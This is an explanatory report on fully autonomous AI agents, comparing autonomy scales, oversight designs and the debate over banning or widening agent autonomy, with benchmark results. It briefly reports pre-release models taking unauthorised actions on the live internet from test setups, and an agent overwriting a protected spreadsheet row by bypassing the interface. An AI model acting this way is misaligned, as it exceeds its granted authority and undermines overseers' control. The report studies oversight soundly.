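# Fully autonomous multimodal AI systems and human oversight of them

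## What full autonomy means for a system that sees and acts

A multimodal AI model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. People mostly used early language models by giving them text and getting text back. Developers now also connect models to things they can operate, such as software, vehicles and robots, so that a model's output changes something outside the conversation. Such a system is fully autonomous when it works towards a goal without a person directing, approving or routinely checking its steps. Researchers disagree about how autonomous systems should be. Much of the disagreement is about oversight: whether anyone would notice an unattended system going wrong, whether they could stop it in time, and who would be responsible for the damage.

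### From seeing to acting

An AI system that acts is usually called an "agent", a term with no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents by the service they provide, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes how the software is built, defining an agent as a system in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and concludes that autonomy is a key property in all of them. Here, "agent" means a model set up to choose and carry out actions in a loop, observing the result of each before choosing the next.

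A computer-use agent, for example, operates ordinary software through the screen by repeating a loop. The software around the model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the goal and a record of earlier steps. The model returns a command, such as a click at a certain point or text to type. The software executes the command, takes a new screenshot, and repeats the process until the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on steps or cost. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, credit ReAct with making this pattern explicit. ReAct was an early method that alternated a language model's written reasoning with actions and observations.

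An agent that reads the screen can operate the many programs that have no usable API (application programming interface, a set of commands that one program offers to others). But clicking is less precise than calling an API. An API call specifies an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can check, record or refuse it. The effect of a click depends on which window is active, whether the page has finished loading, and whether a notification has just appeared over the button.

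Robots can run on the same principle. RT-2, a robot-control model, represents motor commands as tokens, the units language models use to process text. Zhu and Cai caution against inferring autonomy from this. Such a model may turn one instruction and one camera image into a short series of movements, while another part of the system holds the goal and decides when to stop.

### Model, harness, environment and delegator

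Since so much of an agent lies outside the model, Zhu and Cai take the whole arrangement as their unit of analysis. They call it a configured system and write it as

$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

*M* is the model. *H* is the harness, the software around the model, including instructions, memory, tools, passwords, permissions, rules for retrying and stopping, and any step that requires a person's approval. *E* is the environment, whatever the agent observes and changes, from a test website to a laboratory bench. *U* is the delegator, the person or institution that sets the goal and grants the authority to act.

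The overseer, who watches, approves, corrects or stops the agent, may be the delegator or someone else. Zhu and Cai also include people outside the system who bear the consequences without having delegated anything. These people may need a way to complain even when the delegator is satisfied with the result.

The harness can change results even when the model stays the same. As evidence, Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers built special commands for searching and editing files. Later experiments show the harness's effect on an everyday office task, filing a travel expense claim. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), an agent confined to the screen opened receipt emails one at a time, dealt with five download warnings, and twice tried to open an invoice that had not finished downloading. An agent with a reusable browser interface fetched the contents of the mailbox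 as structured data. The agent in *CUAWright* (2026) wrote its own shortcuts for the same claim: an 18-line program to find an email by its subject line, open it and print it, and a 12-line program to search the bank account.

These runs differ in more than their harnesses, so comparing them does not isolate the harness's effect. An overseer could follow the clicking agent receipt by receipt on screen, but has to read logs as well when more of the work runs through programs and data calls.

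### Why one ladder of autonomy misleads

Zhu and Cai describe a configured system on three dimensions that vary independently. Delegated authority ranges from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. Persistence over time ranges from a single response, to tasks the agent can pause and resume, to standing duties that recur. Environmental coupling, or closeness to the real world, ranges from a simulation that researchers can reset, to limited live services, to shared social and physical settings where effects are hard to reverse.

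People call a system "more agentic" when any of these increases, or when its model gets stronger, but none of these changes implies the others. A weak model may hold broad credentials, for example, while a strong one has no permission to act. Zhu and Cai give examples from laboratories: a system that plans new experiments but needs a person to move the samples, one that runs an instrument around the clock on a fixed procedure, and one that coordinates several devices while a person approves every scientific decision. A laboratory safety officer would learn very little from ranking these three by autonomy.

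Persistence includes both memory and credentials that outlast a task. Zhu and Cai see a different order of risk in the credentials, because an agent that modifies live systems on a schedule can keep doing so after the policy behind its instructions has changed.

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to carry out a task from the authority to break it into parts, to start it, and to change how people and agents work together. Under that scheme, the same system can have different levels of autonomy in different tasks, so a level describes an assignment rather than a product.

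### Five levels, defined by the user's role

A scale of autonomy is still useful if it measures one thing and its users remember what that is. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation are a similar scale. Lassiter and Bent compare three recent scales for AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels depend on how many tasks the system performs without oversight. Morris and colleagues rank the system's role, from tool to independent agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank the user's role. Theirs is the most useful scale for questions of oversight because it shows what a person can still do at each level. The *TrustX* framework uses it to sort companies' agents by risk.

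At level 1 the user is an *operator*. The user plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps when asked. The agent may suggest an action but does not take it until the user agrees.

At level 2, the user is a *collaborator*. The user and agent plan together, divide the tasks, and can each work on their own part. The user can edit anything the agent has produced and take over at any time, which requires a shared view of progress.

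At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over or edit the output directly.

At level 4, the user is an *approver*. The agent contacts the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. The user can list in advance which actions need permission.

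At level 5 the user is an *observer*. The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles by itself. The user can read the activity logs but can influence the agent only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from the model's capability. They illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI. A very capable agent can operate at level 1 if its developers require it to ask before each step, and a less capable one can operate at level 5 on a simple task.

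Their proposed test of autonomy fits this definition less well. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human help round by round until the agent passes a chosen score, and assigns the level according to how much help it needed. This does not show how much say the agent's developers have left to the user, because an agent that could finish alone may still have a compulsory approval step. The levels also do not measure danger. Feng and colleagues point out that if an agent needs only one easy approval to start earning money, its risks are close to those of an agent that needs none.

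### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and regulators often say a person is *in the loop* when the system must wait for the person's approval before it acts, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. Some writers add a third case, beyond both of these. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for example, labels its highest level of autonomy "human-out-of-the-loop".

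*CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents in construction finance, includes an example of a person in the loop. In the model solution to one task, the agent finds an emailed invoice, reads the amount, matches it to an existing commitment, and prepares a draft bill. It then drafts an email asking the project manager to approve the bill, and stops without posting the bill to the accounts.

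The phrases do not match the five levels exactly. An operator is in the loop for every action. An approver is in the loop for the actions on the list, but may be on the loop or absent for everything else. An observer is on the loop only in a minimal sense, because the only way to intervene is to switch the agent off.

Zhu and Cai object to treating "human in the loop" as a safeguard that a system either has or lacks. A person may approve a plan, confirm a payment, watch a run or inspect the finished work, and sees different things in each role. Someone who only approved the plan cannot catch a wrong figure the agent types two hundred steps later. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person learns of the action but cannot undo it.

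### What counts as fully autonomous

"Fully autonomous" can mean quite different things. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems capable of "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". The paper ranks systems by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels the model picks a branch, then a tool, then whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top level, as Lassiter and Bent present it, is a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. For Feng and colleagues, a system is at the top level only if the user has no channel to it other than the off-switch.

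The expense-claim agent in *CUAWright* shows how differently a system can be rated under these definitions. In about two hours it wrote new programs, ran them, and issued 163 terminal commands. That puts it on or near Mitchell and colleagues' top rung, depending on how strictly one reads "beyond predefined constraints". On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it is far below the top, because expense claims are a tiny part of "all tasks". Its classification under Feng and colleagues' approach depends on how much say the user had during those two hours, which can't be determined from the list of commands.

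The same confusion affects claims about what already exists. Lassiter and Bent, citing work from 2025, write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. By June 2025, Feng and colleagues had placed two systems at level 5: Voyager, which explores the game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. Both claims can be true because they are based on different tests.

In this report, a system is "fully autonomous" when it works towards a goal without a person directing, approving or routinely checking its steps. The term describes how a particular piece of work is arranged, regardless of the model's abilities. A fully autonomous system can still have an off-switch and a person who sets its goal. An agent is not fully autonomous if an overseer follows each step, but a monitoring screen that nobody looks at does not change its status.

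This sense of full autonomy differs from Feng and colleagues' level 5 in two ways. First, their "user" can be another AI agent, so an agent that seeks approval from a second agent counts as level 4 even if no human is involved. Here it counts as fully autonomous because no person is checking. Second, a level 4 agent that is allowed to ask for help but has no reason to during a run also counts as fully autonomous for that run, because it did the whole job unattended.

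### One expense claim at five levels

A travel expense claim shows which work passes from the person to the system at each level of autonomy. The task is adapted from one in the XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer-use agents on long office tasks. An employee who attended a conference and gave a talk at Stanford wants to be reimbursed. The receipts are in an inbox and the charges are on a bank's web page. The claim has to go through an old web portal, and a separate policy document explains the portal's account codes. The employee number and cost centre appear only in a previous claim. The receipts also need careful reading, since the one for four nights in Menlo Park lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99.

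Suppose that Stanford emails midway through to say it will pay for one of the flights itself, which changes the task. Suppose also that the records show a four-night stay for a one-day talk, and only the employee can say whether the extra nights were private.

| Decision | 1. Operator | 2. Collaborator | 3. Consultant | 4. Approver | 5. Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which records to use, and in what order | Person | Person and agent together | Agent, with the person's comments | Agent | Agent |
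| Which amounts and codes to enter | Person, using figures the agent extracts | Agent, with the person free to edit | Agent; person can request changes | Agent | Agent |
| What to do about Stanford's email | Person | Either, with the person free to overrule | Agent, after consulting the person | Agent, unless the change is on the approval list | Agent |
| Whether the extra nights were private | Person | Person | Person, if the agent asks | Person, if the agent stops to ask | Agent, without the facts |
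| Whether to submit | Person | Person, or agent by agreement | Agent, after consulting the person | Person approves, then agent submits | Agent |

At level 3, the agent takes over planning, including the easily overlooked duty of rechecking the inbox. An operator who does the claim with the agent's help will probably notice Stanford's email, since it arrives in the operator's own inbox. When the agent runs the job, someone must have made sure that it checks the inbox again after collecting the receipts. Otherwise, it will claim for a flight that Stanford is paying for, on a form that looks correct.

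Agents at levels 3 and 4 ask the user different kinds of questions. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a level 3 agent may ask what a report should be like, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation. For the expense claim, a level 3 agent would ask which nights were for work, while a level 4 agent might fill in all four nights and ask permission to submit. An employee who agrees in a hurry would then claim for private nights without having thought about them. Although the employee approved the claim, the agent had already decided which nights to include.

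At level 5 the agent has nobody to ask. It can claim four nights, claim one, or leave the hotel out, but each is a guess. A more capable model would also have to guess, because only the employee knows the answer, and it isn't in the inbox, the bank page or the portal. The employee could have included it in the original instructions only by foreseeing the question. Under the wider sense of full autonomy, an agent may work unattended and still stop to ask for one missing fact, since supplying it does not amount to checking the agent's work.

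The level also doesn't specify whether the agent works on real accounts or how long its authority lasts. In *OSWorld 2.0* the inbox, the bank and the portal are copies that the researchers can reset after each run. An employer could use the same agent, at the same level, on real accounts and let it keep the bank password and file a claim every month. A wrong guess about the hotel would then cost real money, and the agent could repeat the mistake the following month.

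## Three views on how far autonomy should go

Disagreements about autonomous agents are mostly about the burden of proof. Opponents of full autonomy want developers to stop short of it because they expect the harm to outweigh any benefit. Gradualists would widen an agent's authority whenever evidence shows that it can handle more. Advocates of wider autonomy think that users give models less autonomy than the models can handle, and that constantly approving an agent's actions is a poor use of people's attention.

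### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues, four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, base their argument on how control is divided between people and the AI system. Each step up their five-level scale gives the system control of another decision. Through the fourth level, an agent can only use functions that people have written. At the fifth, the model writes and runs its own code, so people no longer decide even what the agent can do.

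The researchers collected claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles. They sorted the claims under 14 values and judged how giving an agent more control affects each value.

| Value | Possible benefit | Risk | As autonomy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An accurate system does more useful work | Wrong tool choices, then errors that compound | More risk |
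| Assistiveness | Extends a user's abilities, for example by guiding a blind person on busy stairs | Job losses, over-reliance | More benefit and more risk |
| Consistency | No moods, hunger or tiredness | Different results in similar cases | More risk |
| Efficiency | People get more done, sooner | Finding and fixing chains of errors takes time | More benefit and more risk |
| Equity | A meeting assistant can show who has had time to speak | Biased training data, displaced workers | More benefit and more risk |
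| Flexibility | One agent works with many tools | An agent with access to a bank account could drain it | More risk |
| Humanlikeness | Simulations where experiments on people might do harm | Misplaced trust, emotional dependence | More risk |
| Privacy | Only the agent's provider can see a transaction | Leaks across linked accounts | More risk |
| Relevance | Results suit the individual user | Reinforced prejudice, echo chambers | More benefit and more risk |
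| Safety | Robots take over dangerous jobs such as bomb disposal | Harmless steps combine into harmful ones | More risk |
| Security | Similar to privacy | Hijacking, data theft, automated attacks | More risk |
| Sustainability | Forecasts of fires and floods | Carbon emissions and water use | More benefit and more risk |
| Trust | None listed | People rely on systems that do not deserve it | More risk |
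| Truthfulness | None listed | Scams and false information aimed at individuals | More risk |

The argument rests mainly on safety. Agents act unpredictably, so steps that each look safe can add up to something harmful. An agent that works through a graphical interface has the same control as the user, so it can delete files, post on social media in the user's name or spend from a stored card without setting off any warning. One harm can lead to others. For example, an attacker who hijacks an agent and extracts confidential information can use it to damage the victim's finances and find the next targets. Trust makes these risks worse, because people are more likely to believe a system's errors when it is usually right.

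Mitchell and colleagues also cite a nuclear false alarm from 1980. By their account, warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. The incident is a good reason to keep a person between a warning and a missile launch, and to have several independent warning systems. But we can't tell from it how often people have caused accidents that a machine would have avoided.

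The researchers conclude that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms, so developers should not build them. They accept semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, and ask for reliable override systems and ways to verify that agents cannot break limits set by people. Unlike calls to slow frontier development, their position doesn't require anyone to hold back a model's abilities. They would accept artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broadly human-level abilities, only if people kept some control over it.

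### From "riskier" to "do not build"

Rising risk alone cannot support this conclusion. A model that chooses tools is riskier than one that only produces text, so the same reasoning would rule out every level of autonomy above the lowest. Since Mitchell and colleagues accept the middle levels, they need two more premises: that something changes only at the top level, and that the benefits of that level do not justify the change.

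Their entry on security gives the best support for the first premise. On the lower four rungs, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. On the top rung, the agent writes its own code and can open breaches its developers never foresaw. If that is right, moving to the top rung raises risk more than each earlier step, because safeguards that worked on the lower rungs may fail there.

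But the paper defines its highest level of autonomy in two ways. In its table of levels, a model qualifies if it creates and runs code at a user's request. In the text, the code must also go "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes and runs a program on a sealed test machine, with no passwords or internet connection, meets only the first definition. That broader definition extends the ban to ordinary coding agents, which makes "no clear benefit" hard to defend. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions sampled in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which suggests that customers see some benefit. The ban would affect few products under the narrower definition, and the paper's conclusion would almost follow from the definition itself, since an agent beyond all constraints is beyond human control.

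Other opponents of full autonomy object to a third kind of system, one that sets or changes its own objectives. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes recent position papers that take this view, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) is one of them. This objection would not apply to a coding agent that keeps to its user's goal, however much code it writes. But *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out that an agent could resolve conflicts between values by adjusting its objectives within set limits, and that the line between this and unlimited autonomy may be very fine.

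Mitchell and colleagues can reply that a sealed machine constrains an agent only while the seal holds. They consider it unclear whether an agent might design a process that overrides a guardrail. Zhu and Cai cite an incident report that Anthropic published in August 2026, after Mitchell and colleagues' paper appeared. Pre-release models, which the company was deliberately testing without cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet from test environments that were either misconfigured or intentionally connected to it. As Zhu and Cai note, the report shows that failures occurred in those tests, but not how often they would occur in ordinary use. It does support a conditional version of the ban that most gradualists could accept, under which nobody should give a code-writing agent access to anything important until someone has shown that its limits hold.

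The second premise, that full autonomy has no clear benefit, fits poorly with the researchers' own comparison. They expect assistance, efficiency and relevance to improve as autonomy increases, but do not explain why the improvement would stop before the highest level. Feng and colleagues describe two situations in which even their level 5, where the user can only watch the agent or switch it off, might be justified. The material may be so complex that a person's involvement makes the result worse, or the agent may work in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world. They add that the risks may still outweigh the benefits in most cases.

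The comparison also gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Nine of the 14 values show only rising risk, but that count does not show whether a particular job is worth delegating. Defenders of a ban can answer that nobody needs exact sizes when a mistake could kill someone. That is convincing for the paper's examples of autonomous surgeons and missile systems, but much less so for an agent analysing a copy of a sales database.

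The ban depends on what an agent can do, not on whether anyone is watching, which also limits its value to anyone mainly worried about absent overseers. An agent that uses only approved tools could pay invoices all night with nobody present and still count as semi-autonomous. A coding agent whose user reads every line before it runs would, on the broad description, count as fully autonomous. Keeping a person involved may also work less well than the 2025 paper assumes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

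### Widening autonomy step by step

Gradualists would decide about each use separately instead of banning one type of agent. This is possible because, as Feng and colleagues argue, autonomy is a design decision and does not automatically increase when a model improves. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but regularly asks for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

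Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to record such decisions. A certificate is a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. It applies to one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment. To get one, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. Autonomy cases are based on safety cases, in which developers argue from evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. The outside body runs its own private tests, then issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or a better case. The certificate stays with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

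A change to the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate. A developer that adds a tool for editing a database, or moves the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, has to apply for renewal, though a minor change could go through a faster review.

Certificates would help examiners decide what to test. They could concentrate on long-term planning in agents at level 4 or 5, and on how agents at level 2 or 3 decide when to ask for the user's feedback. Developers who combine agents from several companies could also use certificates to avoid bad combinations. A group of level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

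A certificate would show that an agent involves its user to a certain degree, but not that it is safe or good at its job. A level 4 agent that fills in an expense claim wrongly and then asks permission to submit it has still behaved as certified.

Graduated autonomy applies the same idea to everyday operation. The organisation running an agent requires approval at certain points, especially before actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to undo. It records the agent's performance and relaxes some of these requirements once the record is good enough. An accounts department might begin by approving every payment and later approve only large payments and those to new suppliers.

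Zhu and Cai describe more fully what the record should contain. They define "justified delegation" as the largest class of tasks for which a configured system can demonstrate that it is competent enough, stays within a limited authority, provides evidence of its results and side effects, and returns to a safe state when its assumptions turn out to be wrong. They find that developers often document better decisions or access to more tools, but less often document checking and recovery.

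A more capable agent may therefore deserve less authority than a weaker one. Zhu and Cai compare a narrow coding agent with a stronger general model that operates an account by looking at the screen. The coding agent may be easier to verify because people can test its work and check it against the previous version. A narrow agent with strong evidence behind it may deserve wide use within its field.

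### What evidence would count, and who would judge it

A single successful run is weak evidence for leaving an agent alone. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding $k$ times in a row is

$$P(k \text{ successes}) = p^k$$

An agent that files 95% of expense claims correctly has about a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of agents in retail and airline customer service, where they were much less likely to succeed on every one of several attempts than on a single attempt.

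Rare failures are harder to rule out. Suppose an agent has made $n$ similar, independent payments without a mistake. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with this record, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$p_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 correct payments, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, or around 100 bad payments in the next 10,000. An accounts department might accept that rate for small refunds, which it can correct, but not for large transfers abroad.

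The test also needs to resemble the job. Zhu and Cai describe a 2025 evaluation of language-model agents that operated an atomic-force microscope. Agents that did well on questions about the subject did not reliably do well in the laboratory, and some strayed from their instructions. An employer who relied on the question-and-answer scores would have given the agents too much freedom.

For physical systems, Zhu and Cai recommend testing the agent in stages. Researchers first test it on recorded or simulated data, then on real hardware with harmless materials. The agent next carries out limited procedures, with an expert present and stopping conditions agreed in advance. Researchers then introduce faults, such as conflicting sensor readings, to see whether it recovers. They let it work unattended for longer or give it more freedom in its experiments only after all these stages.

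Zhu and Cai want operators to keep collecting evidence after release. Operators would count the tasks that an agent attempts, declines, refers to a person or abandons, and those that people later correct or reverse. They would also record how serious the failures were and how much human work the agent needed. The total number of attempts matters because a company could otherwise publish a hundred successes and leave out a thousand failures.

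The gradualists are less clear about who should judge the evidence. Feng and colleagues suggest that certificates could come from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as the AI testing organisation METR, or for-profit companies. A company that depended on fees from the developers it examined would have a reason to be lenient. Under graduated autonomy, the judge may be the organisation running the agent, which knows the work well but saves money every time it drops an approval requirement. Zhu and Cai offer justified delegation as a heuristic rather than a certified score, so it has no examiner, but they warn against using the acting model as the only judge of its own work, since its judgements would share its errors.

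An opponent of full autonomy could object that gradualists gather part of their evidence by exposing people to the agent's mistakes. The early record also comes from supervised work. If the people approving an agent's payments corrected errors without recording them, a clean record partly reflects their skill, and nobody knows how the agent will perform without them. A new model or tool weakens the record further, because the evidence came from a different system.

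Gradualists can answer that operators should start an agent on actions they can undo, count every human correction as a failure, and test again after important changes. They can also keep requiring human approval for irreversible actions, however good the agent's record becomes. This is reasonable, but it requires a lot of testing. A company that updates its agent every few weeks may replace each version before collecting enough evidence about it.

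### The case for wider autonomy now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI similarly argue that models can already do more than people ask of them.

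Anthropic supports the claim with data from its coding agent, Claude Code. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. These longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the increase was steady, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could work more autonomously than they did in practice. Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3.

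Someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless file edits also has less attention for the one change that could break a live website. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because such rules would create friction without necessarily making the work safer. Its experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, and the company concludes that oversight depends on being able to step in when it matters. Gradualists share some of this concern. Zhu and Cai warn that approval requests can be too frequent, too technical or too late, and that people may accept a recommendation because the agent presented it confidently.

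Mitchell and colleagues report the argument that strong AI systems could help counterbalance human error and irrationality. They reply that people should always keep some control, but this doesn't answer the point about error. A human reviewer can miss an agent's mistakes or spoil correct work.

A simple calculation shows when this matters. Let $e$ be the share of an agent's actions that are wrong, $d$ the share of those errors that a reviewer catches and fixes, and $f$ the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

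$$d\,e > f\,(1-e)$$

Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 actions, and the reviewer catches half of them but spoils 1% of the correct actions. The reviewer removes 50 mistakes and adds nine. If a better agent makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 actions, the same reviewer removes five and adds about ten. Review then makes the work worse unless the agent's mistakes do at least twice as much harm as the reviewer's. They often would, since sending money to a criminal, for example, usually does far more harm than delaying a legitimate payment.

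This calculation provides the best argument for wider autonomy because it does not depend on how long agents run. Advocates would have to measure the error rates of an agent, a person doing the same work, and the two together, because the agent's error rate means little by itself.

### What the companies claim and what they sell

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all sell AI models or products that use them, and customers who delegate more work are likely to buy more. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, and much of the material for checking it is in Anthropic's own study.

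The comparison between five hours and 42 minutes is weak because METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while Anthropic's is the time the software ran. An agent might do five hours of human work in 40 minutes, in which case there would be no gap. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, but still takes them together as a sign that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. METR's figure is also for tasks at which the model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept from an agent handling their accounts unsupervised.

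The longer turns are also inconclusive. Some users let the agent run for longer, but that does not mean the work turned out well. Anthropic mentions other possible causes, including more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

The figures from Anthropic's staff are better evidence because they measure both success and independence. But the users worked for the company that built the agent, and Claude itself judged whether each session had succeeded. Newer models may also explain part of the improvement, in which case the figures would show rising capability more than unused capability.

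It is also unclear how far the results apply outside programming. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and compare it with the previous version. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Its staff figures and turn lengths come from Claude Code, which is used mostly for software engineering, and the turn lengths were measured in interactive sessions that a user could interrupt. These figures provide little evidence about an agent that handles insurance claims overnight.

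Anthropic's recommendations are more cautious than the phrase "deployment overhang" might suggest. The company advises developers to monitor agents after release, train models to recognise when they are uncertain, and give users simple ways to redirect an agent. It opposes requiring approval for every action but does not propose removing human oversight.

Opponents of full autonomy could accept all of Anthropic's figures and still object to the conclusion, because unused capability may be a useful safety margin, much as a bridge can carry more than its permitted load. Anthropic also recognises that reassuring averages can hide the riskiest uses, where a single error can have significant consequences.

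An advocate of wider autonomy would reply that safety margins leave useful work undone and have people checking harmless steps when they could be studying the dangerous ones. This reply is strong where errors do little harm and are easy to spot, as in a draft program that people will test before release. Gradualists would probably allow more autonomy there too. For payments, medical records and other areas where mistakes are serious or hard to detect, advocates would need evidence that the data from Claude Code does not provide.

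### The facts on which the views depend

Advocates of wider autonomy believe that agents can already do more by themselves, while Mitchell and colleagues expect errors to compound over many steps. This disagreement would narrow with better evidence on whether agents can finish long tasks unattended, cope when circumstances change, and avoid mistakes that leave the work looking correct. Driverless cars and robots raise the same question in settings that nobody can reset after an accident. It would help to know how they compare with people doing the same work and how much human help they still need.

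Each view also gives people some part in controlling agents. Can a person supervising an agent notice and correct its errors in time, and does that ability last? If people cannot keep up, can software supervise instead, or will it miss the same errors as the agent it checks?

Gradualists rely on limits to an agent's authority, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that such limits will hold once an agent can write its own code. It remains an open question whether developers can keep an agent within its permissions and whether someone can stop it before it does serious damage. It is also unsettled who is responsible when harm occurs and what the law expects of the people assigned to oversee the agent.

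## What a system needs before it can work unattended

An agent that nobody is checking has to do what a supervisor would otherwise do. It has to detect when a click has missed, retain an instruction from an hour ago, recognise that the job has changed, and catch errors in a finished form. Agents that operate office software now handle single actions well but are much worse at these duties. The evidence comes mainly from tests on copies of real desktops, where researchers can inspect every file and account after the agent has stopped.

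### From a screenshot to a click

A screenshot is a grid of coloured pixels, and to click on something, the model has to turn that grid into a single position. Its image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The model combines these numbers with the rest of its input and writes a command, for example to click 1,140 pixels from the left edge and 212 from the top. The harness scales the position back up if it shrank the screenshot beforehand. The operating system then treats the click like one from a real mouse.

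The model can click in the wrong place because it misjudges the target or because the target has moved. It works from a still image, and the screen can change while it decides what to do. In a hotel-booking task from *OSWorld 2.0*, a promotional pop-up that a person could easily close drifts across the page. The agent correctly locates the close button but clicks where it used to be. The same problem occurs on ordinary pages when an advertisement loads late and pushes everything below it down.

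Developers have some ways around this. The researchers who ran the hotel task made the software pause for three seconds after each action to give the page time to settle. They also tried letting the model send several commands at once. With this "batching", Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 103 rounds of looking and acting per task instead of 190, and it finished slightly more tasks. However, the model has to choose the later commands in a batch by guessing what the earlier ones will do.

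An agent can also bypass the visible interface by writing code or editing files directly. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort that way, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between code and the interface. Editing a file directly is fast, but it skips whatever the application would have shown or prevented. When GPT-5.5 had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet, it edited the underlying file and overwrote a protected row.

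### A test built from long office jobs

The hotel task is one of 108 in *OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in June 2026. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task, and nearly 70% take more than an hour. The tasks include filling in a visa application, editing a video, and rebuilding a mechanical part from an engineering drawing. The agent works on a real desktop system with ordinary programs and 31 websites that the researchers host, including copies of email, banking and team-chat services.

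Each task starts partway through someone's work, with old messages, half-finished files and past records. Some of the facts the agent needs appear only in those records. In ten tasks, the situation can change while the agent is working, usually because a message arrives. Six tasks require the agent to ask the user something. Another AI model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, working from tutorials, online discussions and their own jobs. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to continue on a large scale. The tasks are realistic, but they reflect office work as careful outsiders understand it and may leave out habits and exceptions that a professional would know.

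The researchers score each task by comparing the computer's final state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 on average. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, but it receives partial credit for the ones it passes. Programs do most of the checking, and AI judges contribute about 12% of the total score. Two people independently did every task to confirm that it was possible. The researchers also looked for loopholes. For example, a program that checked only the stops on a route would accept driving directions when the task was to find the shortest walk.

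In the June results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and earned 49.5% partial credit, at roughly a third of the cost per task. Both agents did about half of what the checkpoints required, but Opus completed whole tasks more often.

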